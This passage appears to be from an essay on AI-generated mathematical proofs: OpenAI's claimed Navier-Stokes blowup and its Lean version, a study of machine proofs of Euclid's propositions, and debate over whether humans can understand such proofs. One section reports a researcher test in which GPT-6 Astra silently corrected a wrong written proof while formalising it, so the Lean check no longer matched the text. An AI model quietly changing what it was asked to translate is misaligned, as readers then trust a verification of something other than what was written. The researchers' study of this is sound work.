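OpenAI announced its own result on 8 September, twelve hours after Buckmaster announced his. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found a blowup for the full Navier-Stokes equations in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. The paper has 166 pages, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines.

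In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite. Some terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. This picture is fairly easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why the terms cancel.

Two weeks later, specialists had made little more progress. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof wasn't written for people and didn't indicate which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. He still expected it to help the field after "some serious re-writing".

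Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof seven weeks after the announcement. Seven weeks isn't long for a result of this size. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians didn't publish full accounts of it until 2006.

Maynard and Gómez-Serrano describe a text that is hard to use, but neither identifies an idea he studied and couldn't grasp. A better-organised version, with summaries of its parts, would make the text easier to use, but it wouldn't help anyone cognitively closed to one of the proof's concepts. Nobody has yet produced that version, so we can't yet test whether it would be enough for people to understand the proof.

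### Which proof did the computer check?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, also found that the Lean proof isn't a translation of the written one. In one lemma, the written argument bounds a function's derivatives using four further orders of derivative of another function, but the Lean version needs five because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments.

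In one example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the new one equals −1. When they asked for a Lean version, the model silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this version, which confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

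Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a reader who gets stuck on page 96 can no longer be sure that the problem is their own understanding, because no computer has confirmed the step as written. Reports that people can't follow the paper are therefore weaker evidence of a human limit than they would be if researchers knew the text was correct.

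They also argue that translating a mathematical text faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, and that no general method can do this reliably for every text. Specialists can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

### Different routes through Euclid

Unlike these accounts, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how far machine proofs differ from human ones, though on much easier material. The researchers asked three language models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. For each proposition, they gave each model only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier results it was allowed to cite.

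The similarity score for two proofs is the number of results both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Pairs of machine proofs scored about 0.68 on average, but a machine proof and Euclid's scored only about 0.37. About 40 per cent of the machines' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 per cent of Euclid's. The models often argued directly from definitions and axioms where Euclid cited a theorem he had already proved.

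Most of this difference is in the level of detail. For one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, about 68 per cent of the proofs followed Euclid's reasoning but cited more or fewer steps than he did, and 5 per cent cited exactly the same ones. The other 27 per cent used different reasoning.

| Model | Proofs by a different route | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 27% | 568 |
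| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7% | 702 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 375 |

Euclid's proofs average 314 words in English translation. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are both newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, but one model's proofs stayed closer to Euclid's and the other's moved further away. In this small comparison, greater ability didn't reliably make proofs less human.

Opus's proofs took a different route from the human proofs more often when the propositions were harder. Li and colleagues classified 10 per cent of its proofs as taking a different route among the propositions with the shortest human proofs, and 69 per cent among those with the longest. Research mathematics is much harder than Euclid, so machine proofs there may differ even more. But a proof can take a different route and still be comprehensible. Two human experts reviewed a sample of the proofs that took different routes and could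 judge whether the reasoning was valid.

### Familiar methods or ideas nobody can follow?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that machines doing research mathematics use familiar methods and push them further than people had managed. In August the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed that most of the machines' successes were counterexamples. He attributed these to wide knowledge and the exploration of paths that people would think unlikely to work, as Gamburd reports. Gowers said he would be more impressed by new and surprising methods that seemed natural in hindsight. The Navier-Stokes result also answers a question with a kind of counterexample, and it came from a human strategy.

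People have also found ideas that were unclear in the original machine proofs. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) studies how hard it is to compute how sensitive certain neural networks are to changes in their input. Language models supplied proofs that had gaps and were too technical. The researchers reworked them and noticed that one used an interesting geometric fact without singling it out, so they stated it as a separate lemma.

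Machines can also help make proofs shorter. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), a person found a long first proof, and language models then helped find a much shorter one. The researchers then gave a model an outline of the argument and kept removing hints to learn how much of the outline it needed to recover the main steps. When they gave two leading models only the statement of the theorem, neither found a complete proof.

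These examples fit Deutsch's expectation that people can turn a machine's skill into an explanation, though McGinn can accept them too. People who succeeded wrote the two research papers, and those who gave up on a machine proof would have had less reason to write about it.

### More proofs than readers

The less favourable reports from October are hard to interpret. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician looked up one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Editors also reject badly written papers by people. He was deciding whether the paper deserved more of his time, so his reaction doesn't show whether he could have understood it after a year's work.

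Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that checking all the manuscripts could take years. If each of the 719 that remain took a specialist a month, one specialist would need sixty years to check them all, but 719 specialists could finish in a month. A backlog like this shows that mathematicians are short of time. Deutsch and McGinn would both expect it, so it doesn't favour either of them.

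Some proofs have had almost no readers simply because they were withheld. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians haven't seen the proof, so we don't yet know whether they could understand it.

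Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that nobody could fathom in a lifetime, because training rewards a system when the proof checker accepts its work, whether or not anyone can read it. This is a good reason to expect unreadable texts unless companies also reward clarity. But Gamburd has no example of such a proof, and he assumes that people can still read OpenAI's 166 pages. The proofs he imagines are vast and tangled, which is closer to Yampolskiy's idea of a limit than to McGinn's.

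### Provers that never read human mathematics

The models behind these results learned from human papers and textbooks, and OpenAI's agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet. The models therefore probably use human definitions and methods, even when they combine them in new ways. People's success with these models' proofs is weaker evidence of how well they would do with proofs from a learner that formed its mathematical concepts without human help.

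Gamburd explains that the number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of such a learner. A prover would start with no outside data or theory, just as AlphaZero started chess with only the rules. Researchers would then ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true, in the form Ramanujan gave it a century ago. People needed large bodies of theory to prove the conjecture, and Sarnak predicts that the machine would fail. If it succeeded, he thinks people would know that important statements were true without understanding why.

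That last step is less certain than the rest. A prover that succeeded might have produced new theories that people could try to learn. If specialists still couldn't see why the proof worked after years of study, while other machines quickly learned the same theories, this would be much better evidence for alien concepts than any proof that people have struggled with so far.
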